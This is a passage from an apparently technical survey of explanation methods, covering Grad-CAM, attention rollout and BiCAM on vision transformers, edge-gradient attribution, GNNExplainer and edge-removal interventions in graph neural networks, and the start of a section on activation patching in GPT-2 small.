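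A simpler explanation is that Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer. Their published example is blank, as it would be if the target were that layer's output, where the patches have no gradient. All the pixels would then have the same score and be removed in an arbitrary order, so the deletion area should be close to the random one, as it was. This would also undermine their estimate that direct access to attention accounts for about 42% of rollout's advantage, which uses Grad-CAM's 0.492. Their other comparison does not depend on Grad-CAM. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so combining all twelve layers did help on this network.

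The results also depend on the data. The wafer maps measure only 64 by 64 pixels, and a Swin network's final grid on them was 2 by 2. A heatmap that can only distinguish quarters of the image is of little use for finding a small cluster of defects. Grad-CAM also did no better than random on the two convolutional networks. On a ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.486, against 0.498 for random.

Rollout's lead also depended on the replacement value. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's deletion area rose to 0.693, worse than the 0.559 for Grad-CAM on the ResNet-18. They point out that blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Picard and colleagues tried nine replacement values on a vision transformer and found that the ranking of methods changed with the replacement, so they judged the deletion test as unreliable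 there as on a ResNet-50. RISE had the best score on the wafer maps, 0.093, but it also hides pixels by setting them to zero, so it measures almost the same thing as the test.

Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on photographs of industrial products, using networks pretrained on other images. This time rollout had the worst deletion area of the four network-method pairs, 0.770, but its heatmaps overlapped most with the defects. The transformer paired with rollout was also the least accurate of the four networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

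### Evidence against a class

Rollout has no negative scores, and Grad-CAM sets its negative totals to zero. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep them. Their method, BiCAM, scores the information that each patch sends to the class token. If α is the attention weight from the class token to patch i in one head, v is the information the patch offers, and w is the gradient of the logit with respect to what the class token receives, the patch's score is

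score = α (v · w)

BiCAM adds these scores over the heads and over the last eight of twelve layers. With ordinary attention weights, each term would be input×gradient for one computation edge. This is a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if the patch's message were removed while the attention weights stayed fixed. BiCAM softens the attention weights first, so its scores are not exactly this estimate. The gradient enters through the class token, which avoids the blank heatmaps that Grad-CAM produces at the last layer.

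In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative ones when the chosen class is "tusker". Choosing "zebra" reverses the signs. Su and Luo caution that a negative score describes the effect of a very small change and does not prove that the "tusker" score would rise if the zebra were removed.

The faithfulness test on ViT-B/16 set patches to zero in two orders, lowest-scored first and highest-scored first. The measure is the area under the curve for the lowest-first order minus the area for the highest-first order, so higher is better.

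| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes per image | COCO, two classes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| AGCAM, attention weighted by gradients | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

Rollout falls furthest behind on images with two classes because it gives every class the same heatmap and so cannot separate the objects. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is modest. On those images, most of it comes from ranking the supporting patches better, and little comes from the negative scores. When the lowest-scored patches, which hold the evidence against the class, were removed first, the areas on VOC were 0.931 for BiCAM and 0.928 for AGCAM.

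Su and Luo chose their settings by how well the positive scores overlapped with the objects. Using all twelve layers would have raised faithfulness on VOC from 0.463 to 0.475, and softening the attention further would have raised it to 0.490, but both changes reduced the overlap.

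## Edge gradients in graph neural networks

In a molecule or a citation network, much of the information lies in which nodes are connected. If each edge enters the calculation as a weight of 1, it has a numeric value like a pixel in a vision model, and one backward pass can score every edge in the graph. But the network reuses the same edges in every layer, so an edge's gradient can overstate the effect of removing it, even in a network without nonlinear units.

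### Message passing

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers hᵥ for each node v, starting with the node's features, such as the type of atom. In each layer, every neighbour u sends v a message, v combines the messages, and v updates its own list. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, use these three steps as the general definition. In a simple version, the message is a learned matrix W times hᵤ, and v adds up the messages and applies a nonlinear function φ:

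hᵥ′ = φ(Σᵤ W hᵤ), summed over the neighbours u of v

Each layer has its own W. After two layers, a node's list depends on nodes up to two steps away. A node classifier computes its target score from one node's list, while a graph classifier first pools the lists of all nodes.

Architectures differ mainly in how they combine messages. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) give the formulas for eight architectures in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. A graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each message by √(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a node's number of connections, including one to itself. A graph attention network (GAT) computes a weight for each neighbour from the features of the node and that neighbour. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the messages without dividing them and passes the sum through a small neural network.

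### Attaching a weight to an edge

To score an edge, multiply its message by a weight ωᵤᵥ:

hᵥ′ = φ(Σᵤ ωᵤᵥ W hᵤ)

With every weight set to 1, the network's output stays the same, but the target score y now has a gradient ∂y/∂ωᵤᵥ for each edge. For a pixel, the gradient and input×gradient are different scores. For an edge with weight 1 they are the same number, and it estimates how much y would fall if the weight went to 0. (A weight of 0 silences the message but leaves the graph's structure in place, which in some networks differs from deleting the edge.)

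Suppose a node with one linear layer receives messages of 4, 1 and −2, which add up to a score of 3. The edge gradients are the same three numbers. Each equals the drop in the score when that edge's weight goes to 0, so removing the third edge raises the score by 2.

Some early work discarded the gradient's sign. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) compared gradient methods with methods that divide the output among the inputs. According to Kakkad and colleagues, one of its gradient scores was the squared size of the gradient at a node or edge. In the example, this score would rank the edge that counts against the prediction above the one that adds 1 to it.

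### Grad-CAM on nodes and then edges

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) also adapted Grad-CAM, which needs no edge weights, to graphs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They replaced the positions in an image with the nodes of a graph. The k-th feature map consists of the k-th number in each node's list, and the averaging, weighting and ReLU steps are the same as for an image.

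The network had three graph convolutions, followed by average pooling and one linear layer. This makes Grad-CAM at the last convolution equivalent to CAM, as it is in image classifiers that end with the same two layers.

They tested it on two tasks with scene graphs, which link the objects in a photograph, and three with molecules. They measured fidelity as the accuracy lost after hiding every node that scored above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain gradient beat Grad-CAM on all five tasks, by 0.53 to 0.11 on a toxicity data set. However, the paper's other statistics imply that the gradient marked almost every atom in those molecules, for both classes. Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes hardly overlapped, so each marked only part of the molecule. The test therefore compared hiding nearly the whole molecule with hiding part of it.

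Pope and colleagues recommended Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size, largely because its maps differed between classes. With only two classes, some of that difference may be automatic, because training pushes the two sets of class weights in opposite directions and the ReLU then keeps only the positive part of each map.

Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, applied the node version to graphs of cells in breast tissue. They asked three pathologists which properties of a cell nucleus help tell tumour types apart, then checked whether the highlighted cells differed in those properties between types. On this test of plausibility, meaning agreement with the pathologists, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did best, scoring 1.71 and 1.74, while randomly chosen cells scored −1.17.

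Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, extended Grad-CAM from nodes to edges. They reasoned that an edge carries the messages Whᵤ and Whᵥ between its two ends, so they scored each message with Grad-CAM and added the results:

score of edge uv = α · Whᵤ + α · Whᵥ

Here α holds the average gradient for each number in a message. The edge version of saliency likewise adds up the gradients of the two messages. One test used a classifier for aromatic molecules and measured how many of the benzene ring's edges were among the top-scored edges. Another removed the top five edges one by one from graphs used for node classification and measured the area under the curve of the falling score. Higher values are better in every column.

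| Method | Benzene ring | Removal, citation network | Removal, co-author network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each edge in turn | 0.90 | 2.14 | 1.59 |
| Saliency | 0.62 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM found the rings almost as well as direct removal did, but it was close to random in the removal tests. Averaging the gradients over nodes probably explains much of this difference. A graph classifier pools all its nodes, so their gradients can be similar and one average can represent them. But a node classifier reads out a single target node, and a neighbour's effect on that node depends on the neighbour's position. The average ignores position, so a node with large values can score highly even if little of its message reaches the target.

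Another weakness of both edge scores is that when one edge matters, other edges at the same node also get credit. This happens because each score is a sum of two node scores, and a node's message travels along all its edges.

### An edge that the network uses twice

The weight-based gradient avoids that problem because each edge has its own weight. It has a different one when the network uses the same edge in several layers. Take two nodes, u and v, joined by one edge with weight w. The network has two linear layers whose learned weights are all 1, and the target score is the final value of v. In the first layer, u receives w times v's feature x. In the second, v receives w times the value at u, so

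y = w · w · x = w²x

The output is w²x, where w is the edge weight and x is the node's feature. Its gradient with respect to w is 2wx, or 2x at w = 1. Removing the edge lowers the output from x to 0, so the gradient is twice the true effect. The two differ because the output is quadratic in the edge weight, even though it is linear in the node's feature.

Giving each layer its own copy of the weight restores the agreement. The output becomes w₁w₂x, which is linear in w₁ and in w₂ separately.

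| Score | Value | Intervention | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the shared weight | 2x | Remove the edge from both layers | x |
| Integrated gradients for the shared weight, from 0 to 1 | x | Remove the edge from both layers | x |
| Gradient for the first-layer copy | x | Remove the edge from the first layer only | x |
| Gradient for the second-layer copy | x | Remove the edge from the second layer only | x |

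Integrated gradients also gives the right answer here, because the average of 2wx as w goes from 0 to 1 is x. Each of the two layerwise scores is correct for removing the edge from that layer alone, but they add up to 2x. Removing both copies reduces the output by only x, since removing either one already cuts the only route.

The double counting can also change the ranking. Suppose a one-way edge from a third node, used only once, brings v another 1.5x in the second layer. Its gradient and the effect of removing it are both 1.5x. The shared edge has a larger gradient than this edge, but removing it has a smaller effect.

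Software often stores an undirected edge as two one-way edges with separate weights. That removes the problem in this example but not in deeper networks. With three layers, information can go from u to v, back to u, and then to v again, using the edge from u to v twice.

### The path decomposition

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for linear networks. The paper unrolls the network so that every node has one copy per layer and every edge leads from one layer to the next. These edges are computation edges, like the connections in language models that researchers score by patching.

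In a linear network without biases, the target score is a sum over all paths from an input node to the target. Each path contributes the starting node's features multiplied by the weights along the way. The contribution of the edge from i to j in one layer is the total for all paths that cross it:

C = (∂y/∂hⱼ) · W · hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the list that node i holds before the layer, and ∂y/∂hⱼ is the gradient of the score with respect to the list that node j holds after the layer. C is also the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's copy of the edge weight.

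Every path crosses exactly one edge in each layer. Removing one copy of an edge therefore deletes the paths through it and lowers the score by exactly C. Removing several edges from the same layer lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, because no path uses two of them. For the same reason, the contributions in any one layer add up to y. The contributions of edges in different layers can't be added this way, since one path can cross both.

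With ReLUs, C is still the gradient, but it may not match the effect of removing an edge, because the removal can switch a unit on or off. To extend the result to such networks, He and colleagues assume that every ReLU is active independently with the same probability, which makes the expected output a scaled-down version of a linear network's output. This assumption is doubtful for a trained network, where a ReLU's input determines whether it is active. A result that holds on average over random activations also may not hold for a particular edge in a particular graph.

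Their experiments are better evidence. They trained a four-layer ReLU network to predict the number of steps from a node to the nearest infected node in a random graph. Layerwise gradients and layerwise removal gave very similar scores in all four layers, as measured by cosine similarity. Because cosine similarity ignores overall scale, the result supports only the relative sizes of the scores.

The decomposition also gives a fast way to find the path that contributes most. In the infection task, the exact search recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for an earlier method that averages over the numbers at each node.

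### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

GNNExplainer, one of the earliest methods designed for these networks, searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to minimise

prediction loss + a · (sum of the weights) + b · (entropy of the weights)

The first term of the loss is low when the weighted graph gives the original prediction. The second is low when the explanation is small, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The final weights are the edge scores.

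The method follows gradients, so He and colleagues asked when the gradients predict its result. For one linear layer and two classes, they prove that the best explanation contains exactly the edges with a positive contribution. For deeper networks, they need a stronger condition, that the gradient for an edge keeps the same sign as its weight goes from 0 to 1 with the other weights fixed. The best weight for that edge is then 1 if the gradient is positive and 0 if it is negative.

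The node that received messages of 4, 1 and −2 shows how much information this loses:

| Message | Gradient | Absolute gradient | Ideal GNNExplainer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The ideal weights are the same for the edge that adds 4 and the edge that adds 1. The penalty on size would also give a 0 to an edge that carried no information, so the weights don't separate irrelevant edges from opposing ones either.

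The first experiment used a one-layer linear network that predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. Scoring edges with positive gradients as 1 and the rest as 0 gave a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the GNNExplainer scores. Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target identified the edges that opposed the original class. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first produced scores with a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

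On the four-layer infection network, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient rule fell to 0.847. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because neither set of scores can be negative. If half the edges had positive gradients, a mask that marked every edge would have a similarity of 0.71 to the rule.

To find out how often the condition on the sign holds, He and colleagues trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real data sets. They lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checked whether its gradient changed sign. The sign changed for almost all edges in graph classification but for only a small percentage in node classification, where it changed slightly more often in the more nonlinear networks.

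The graph classification result is also a problem for edge gradients. If the slope changes sign as an edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, the score may fall at first but end up higher once the edge is gone. The gradient at 1 can then have the wrong sign for the effect of removing the edge. The graph classifiers also used layer normalisation, which rescales a node's numbers and may have contributed to the sign changes. The GATs with four and five layers did no better than guessing on one text data set.

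### A benchmark on two-layer networks

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explanation methods on predictions about nodes and edges. They trained two-layer GCNs and GATs on three classification data sets and two regression data sets, each used for both node and edge tasks. For each task and data set, they explained the same 100 predictions with every method. The full benchmark required about two million explanations.

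Their measure of faithfulness, edge pertinence, is a deletion test with a random comparison. It has three steps.

1. Remove edges from the highest score to the lowest until the prediction changes, up to a maximum of 100 edges.
2. Remove the same number of edges in random order, and repeat this with many random orders.
3. Count the share of steps at which the scored order has lowered the output further than the random order.

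A random ranking should score about 0.5. Ties count as failures, so a method can fall below 0.5 without being worse than random.

| Method | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input×gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
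| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GraphMask learns which messages it can switch off in each layer. The table omits deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation. Deconvolution scored within 0.01 of guided backpropagation in the first, third and fourth columns and also reached 1.00 in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored between 0.58 and 0.75.

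Input×gradient and saliency probably differ in the deletion test because saliency takes the absolute value of the gradient, as Simonyan and colleagues did for pixels. Without that step, the two would be identical for an edge with weight 1. Because saliency ignores the sign, the test removes edges that oppose the prediction along with those that support it, and removing the opposing edges pushes the output back up. If this explanation is right, keeping the sign improves the result by 0.18 in node classification and 0.43 in node regression.

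Integrated gradients corrects the double counting in the w²x example, but here it improved on input×gradient by at most 0.01. In networks with only two layers, counting some edges twice seems to have had little effect on the ranking. Integrated gradients also took 0.3 to 1.3 seconds per explanation, while input×gradient took less than 0.03 seconds. Nerini and colleagues recommend input×gradient as the default.

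The poor results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask have been attributed to a lack of access to the model's internals and a reliance on random perturbations. This can't be right for GNNExplainer, which adjusts its weights by following the model's gradients. A better explanation is that GNNExplainer gives similar weights to all the supporting edges, so the weights don't show the size of each edge's effect, which a deletion test needs to rank the edges. This may not be the whole explanation, since scores that reliably separated supporting edges from opposing ones should still clearly beat a random order. The weights also start at random values, so stopping the search early would leave some of that randomness in the ranking.

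Two-layer networks are an easy case for gradients because they have only one nonlinear step between the layers, and the regression networks used a leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero. Outside researchers can't readily extend the test to deeper networks, because the code is proprietary and the team shares only selected snippets on request. The benchmark also excluded several well-known methods, including SubgraphX and PGExplainer, because they lacked an open-source licence or did not cover all the tasks.

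### Harder architectures and random edges

Longa and colleagues tested twelve methods on eight architectures, using artificial data sets with known correct explanations. In graph classification, GCN was the easiest architecture to explain on average and GIN the hardest, both by agreement with the known explanation and by fidelity, which they measured by keeping or removing the highlighted nodes. GIN was hardest on three of the four data sets by both measures.

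It is unclear why most methods do badly on GIN. Their GIN used a single-layer network inside each update, so it was no more nonlinear than a GCN. They suggest a possible bias, because researchers have developed and tested most explanation methods on GCNs. Adding up messages without dividing them is not a sufficient explanation, because GraphConv does the same and gave the best results overall with gradient methods. Edge gradients on GraphConv agreed best with the known answers, and integrated gradients over its edges had the highest fidelity.

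Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), cited by He and colleagues, found that on some data sets existing methods may not reliably outperform randomly chosen edges on a measure of unfaithfulness.

The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Longa and colleagues found that gradient methods did better on node classification, while methods that alter the graph agreed better with the known answers on graph classification. For graph classification, SubgraphX, which searches for important connected pieces of the graph, held up best across architectures. Almost every edge gradient changed sign in graph classification, a task that Nerini and colleagues did not test. Their results support input×gradient as a default for node and edge predictions in shallow GCNs and GATs, but they are weak evidence for using it on a deep GIN that classifies whole molecules.

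## Two meanings of removing an edge from a graph

Setting an edge's weight to 0 stops the message sent along it, but the edge may still count toward the receiving node's number of connections. Deleting the edge changes that number too. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that these two interventions can change the output by different amounts. A ranking of edges can therefore do better in a deletion test that uses one intervention than in a test that uses the other.

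### Deleting the edge or blocking its message

Structural deletion removes the edge and runs the network on the remaining graph, so the network recomputes everything that depends on the connections, such as the node degrees in a GCN or the attention weights in a GAT. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged.

Suppose a node averages three incoming messages of 6, 3 and 3, which gives 4.

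| Intervention | Calculation | Node's value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the edge carrying 6 | (3 + 3)/2 | 3 | −1 |
| Suppress the message of 6 | (0 + 3 + 3)/3 | 2 | −2 |
| Delete an edge carrying 3 | (6 + 3)/2 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Suppress a message of 3 | (6 + 0 + 3)/3 | 3 | −1 |

For an edge carrying a message of 3, deletion and suppression move the average in opposite directions. Deleting the edge raises the average because 3 is below it, whereas suppressing the message lowers the average because it substitutes zero for 3, just as removing a pixel can mean substituting black for its color.

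The gap between the two results comes entirely from the messages that remain. Deleting the edge that carries 6 raises the coefficient of the other two messages from 1/3 to 1/2, which adds (1/2 − 1/3) × (3 + 3) = 1. If the removed message had been 600, the gap would still be 1. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that this holds in the first layer of any network that sums weighted messages. In later layers, the messages themselves may also differ.

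The correct intervention depends on the question. A chemist needs structural deletion to find out what the model would predict if a bond did not exist, and message suppression to find out whether the model uses the information that travels along the bond.

Existing software uses both meanings. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) looks for the fewest deleted edges that change a prediction and recomputes the degrees from the reduced graph. PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library, instead suppresses messages by multiplying each finished message by the edge's mask value (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*). Even two versions of the same method can differ. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) applied the mask to the table of connections, so a mask value of 0 deletes the edge in a GCN that computes its degrees from the masked table.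 PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer masks the messages.

### When the two interventions coincide

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding messages of zero never changes the combined message. A sum meets this condition, but an average does not, because the zeros still count in the denominator.
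- The coefficient on each remaining message does not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Neither intervention changes the node features, so both runs start with the same values at every node. If these values are still the same before a given layer, each remaining edge carries the same message in both runs, and by the second condition it has the same coefficient. The run with suppression also contains zeros, which make no difference by the first condition. Every node therefore gets the same combined message and the same update in both runs. After the last layer, the values at every node are the same in both runs, and since neither intervention removes a node, the outputs are equal.

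Di Mauro and colleagues tried removing every possible set of edges from one small graph, using untrained networks, to show what happens when a condition fails. GATv2 is a revised version of GAT, and GraphSAGE is an architecture that can add up or average its messages.

| Network | Zero messages make no difference | Coefficients ignore other edges | Largest gap in a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
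| GraphSAGE, sum | Yes | Yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | Yes | No | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | Yes | No | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, average | No | Yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks have the same weights, so the gap of 0.410 comes from averaging alone. A network can also break both conditions without any gap. For example, if a node multiplies each message by its current number of incoming edges and then averages, the multiplication cancels the division in the average, and the result is a plain sum.

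The requirement that no node disappears matters in practice. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) ranked explanation methods by faithfulness on six data sets, once with edges deleted and once with their weights set to zero. The top three methods differed between the two rankings on five of the data sets. On two of those five, the only model tested was a GIN, for which deleting an edge and setting its weight to zero should give the same result. However, the paper's deletion procedure also reduced the number of nodes, which may explain the difference.

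### The position of the gate

Di Mauro and colleagues apply integrated gradients to edges by giving each edge a gate g that increases from 0 to 1. Setting g to 0 suppresses the message if the gate multiplies the finished message, but deletes the edge if the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention weights. The edge gradient ∂y/∂ω estimates the effect of suppression because ω is a weight on the finished message.

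In the averaging example, put a gate on the edge carrying 6 and leave the other two edges open. The node's value is then

- (6g + 3 + 3)/3 with the gate on the message
- (6g + 3 + 3)/(g + 2) with the gate before the averaging

When the gate is on the message, the slope is 2 for every g, so the gradient and integrated gradients both give 2, the exact effect of suppression. When the gate is applied before the averaging, the slope falls from 1.5 at g = 0 to 2/3 at g = 1. Its average over that range is 1, so integrated gradients gives 1, the exact effect of deletion. The gradient at the intact graph gives 2/3, which underestimates that effect.

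This exact match holds because only one gate moves. In the experiments, all the gates open together, so completeness determines the sum of the scores but not each score. The calculation took between 100 and 6,400 steps per explanation to bring the error in that sum below 5%.

### Crossing construction with evaluation

A deletion test requires choosing an intervention twice, once for scoring the edges and once for removing them. For each graph, Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients to build a structural ranking and a suppression ranking, then tested both rankings with both interventions. They removed the top 10% to 50% of edges and measured the area under the curve of the fall in the target score, where a larger area means a larger fall.

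Two differences summarise the four areas. Under structural deletion, the structural ranking's advantage is its area minus the suppression ranking's. Under message suppression, the suppression ranking's advantage is its area minus the structural ranking's. The sum of the two advantages is called the interaction, and a positive value means that rankings do relatively better when the test matches their construction. One ranking may still do better on both tests. For example, if the structural ranking's advantage is 2 and the suppression ranking's is −1, the structural ranking has the larger area in both tests, but the interaction is 1.

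The experiment used nine graph classification data sets and networks with two to five layers, with ten training runs at each depth. In all nine GIN controls, the two interventions agreed to within 10⁻⁵ on the target logit, as the proof requires, which confirms that the software carries out the interventions correctly. Excluding a toxicity data set on which the classifiers had learned almost nothing left eleven combinations of data set and network, eight with GCN and three with GATv2.

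The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in nine of those, each ranking did better than the other under the intervention it matches. The table shows the matching ranking's advantage for six combinations, along with the results of a similar experiment on GNNExplainer. The first three data sets are artificial, and the others contain molecules.

| Data set and network | Integrated gradients, deletion | Integrated gradients, suppression | GNNExplainer, deletion | GNNExplainer, suppression |
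|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or cycle (BA-2Motifs), GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| Combined shapes (BA-MultiShapes), GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| Distance between shapes (Synth-Dist), GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| Enzyme inhibitors (BACE), GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Enzyme inhibitors (BACE), GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

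Integrated gradients had two exceptions, BA-2Motifs and Synth-Dist, where the suppression ranking had the larger average area for both interventions. The interaction on BA-2Motifs also varied with depth, from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

As expected, scores built around one intervention predict that intervention better, but the size of the effect matters for benchmarks. Because the tests cover half the edges and the interaction adds two advantages, the interaction equals the matching ranking's average advantage across both tests. Measured in probability, it was clearly positive in ten combinations. Removing the edges chosen by the matching ranking lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 4 to 25 percentage points more than removing those chosen by the other ranking. A benchmark that always suppresses messages could therefore give a poor score to a method that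 accurately predicts the effects of deletion.

For GNNExplainer, both rankings won under their own interventions in only four of the 11 combinations. The structural ranking clearly won under deletion in nine, but the suppression ranking clearly won under suppression in only five. One likely reason is that GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve the prediction, so its weights do not directly estimate the effect of either kind of removal. Runs from different random starting points also often ranked the same graph's edges differently, and even 1,600 rounds of optimisation did not reliably fix this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how GNNExplainer should apply its mask.

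A separate check kept the ranking from the library's GNNExplainer fixed and changed only the intervention. The area differed clearly between the two interventions in seven of the 11 combinations. It was larger under suppression in five and under deletion in two, so neither intervention is consistently the harsher test.

### Output measures and one-way edges

The result also depends on how the test measures the output. Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis of integrated gradients using the class's probability and its margin, which compares the class's logit with those of the other classes.

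| Measure | Positive interaction | Each ranking wins under its own intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Margin | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Probability | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The interaction changed sign on BA-2Motifs, which the totals do not show. It was −0.542 for the margin and +0.043 for the probability, although only the positive value was statistically clear. With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin and always rises with it, but their average interactions can still differ in sign. A very large change in the margin may barely move a probability that is already close to 0 or 1, so a few graphs with extreme margins can dominate the margin average and hardly affect the probability average.

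It also matters whether the two directions of an undirected edge are removed separately or together. The main experiment scored and removed them separately, so it could block messages from u to v while messages from v to u continued. When Di Mauro and colleagues added the two scores and removed both directions together, each ranking performed best under its own intervention in all 11 combinations. On BA-2Motifs, the interaction for the logit changed from −0.263, which was not clearly different from zero, to +0.332. For a chemical bond or a friendship, removing both directions usually makes more sense, because a one-way bond or friendship does not correspond to anything in the data.

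*Explaining by Removing* (2020) pointed out that every removal-based explanation requires choosing how to remove features and which output to examine. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) found that faithfulness measures for graph networks are not interchangeable. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the intervention, the output measure, the target class and the unit of removal, and testing both interventions if the question does not determine which one to use.

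They tested only graph classification tasks, and all three GATv2 combinations used molecules, so they cannot separate the effect of that architecture from the effect of the data. They chose the logit as the main measure after discarding an earlier run but before seeing the final results. A larger deletion area shows only that the output is sensitive to the chosen intervention, and they do not treat it as proof of a better explanation.

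### Unfamiliar graphs and unfamiliar activations

Both interventions can put a network into a state that never occurred in training. Deleting bonds can leave a chemically impossible molecule. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) describes a mutagenicity data set in which the correct explanation is a chemical group with only two edges. A test that keeps just those two edges gives the network an input far smaller than any whole molecule. Amara and colleagues found that a GIN classified toxic fragments as non-toxic when it received them without the rest of the molecule.

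They responded by training the network further on the reduced graphs, much as ROAR does with images. Before this extra training, accuracy fell even when they removed uninformative edges first, but afterwards it stayed level. In the new test, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. However, on every data set except one, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the correct explanation, so the test could hardly distinguish good rankings from random ones. As with ROAR, the results may also not apply to the original network.

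Suppression keeps the graph intact but can produce impossible values inside the network. Attention weights normally add up to 1, and blocking one message after the network has computed the weights leaves a total below 1. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this by setting the edge's match score to zero before the weights are normalised. This third intervention leaves the edge with a positive weight, because the exponential of 0 is 1. With four neighbours whose scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0, it reduces the first neighbour's weight from 0.71 to 0.25. If the first score is −2, it raises the weight from 0.04 to 0.25.

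Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) argued in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* that a network trained on nodes with many connections may become unstable when most of those connections disappear, and that some edges may matter only because they add to the number of connections. Their method, GraphMask, therefore keeps every edge and replaces unneeded messages with a learned vector instead of zero. Its scores describe the effect of that replacement, which may differ from the effects of both deletion and suppression.

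Explanations can also be evaluated without removing anything, which avoids unfamiliar states. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) relies mainly on agreement with explanations marked by people, partly because removal tests can shift the data and favor explanations with many redundant edges. However, this agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

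## Attribution patching in language models and repairs to its backward pass

Removing a part of a language model, like removing an edge from a graph, requires choosing something to replace it. Researchers often take the replacement value from a second prompt that differs from the first in one detail. Activation patching runs the model again with that value. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result for every part of the model at once. The estimate can be badly wrong, and several repairs change the backward pass so much that it no longer computes a gradient.

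### Activation patching

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer to "John". *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) uses this task, indirect object identification (IOI), as its running example. The original prompt is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt. Activation patching has four steps.

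1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every internal activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace the activation of one component with its saved value.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer, for example by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other component.

A component can be a single neuron, an attention head or the whole residual stream, which is the list of numbers for each token that every layer adds its output to. Both prompts are English sentences whose next word should be a name, so the patch leaves most of the model's processing unchanged and isolates the part that depends on which name comes second.

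The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient for the clean answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and if the model needs both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

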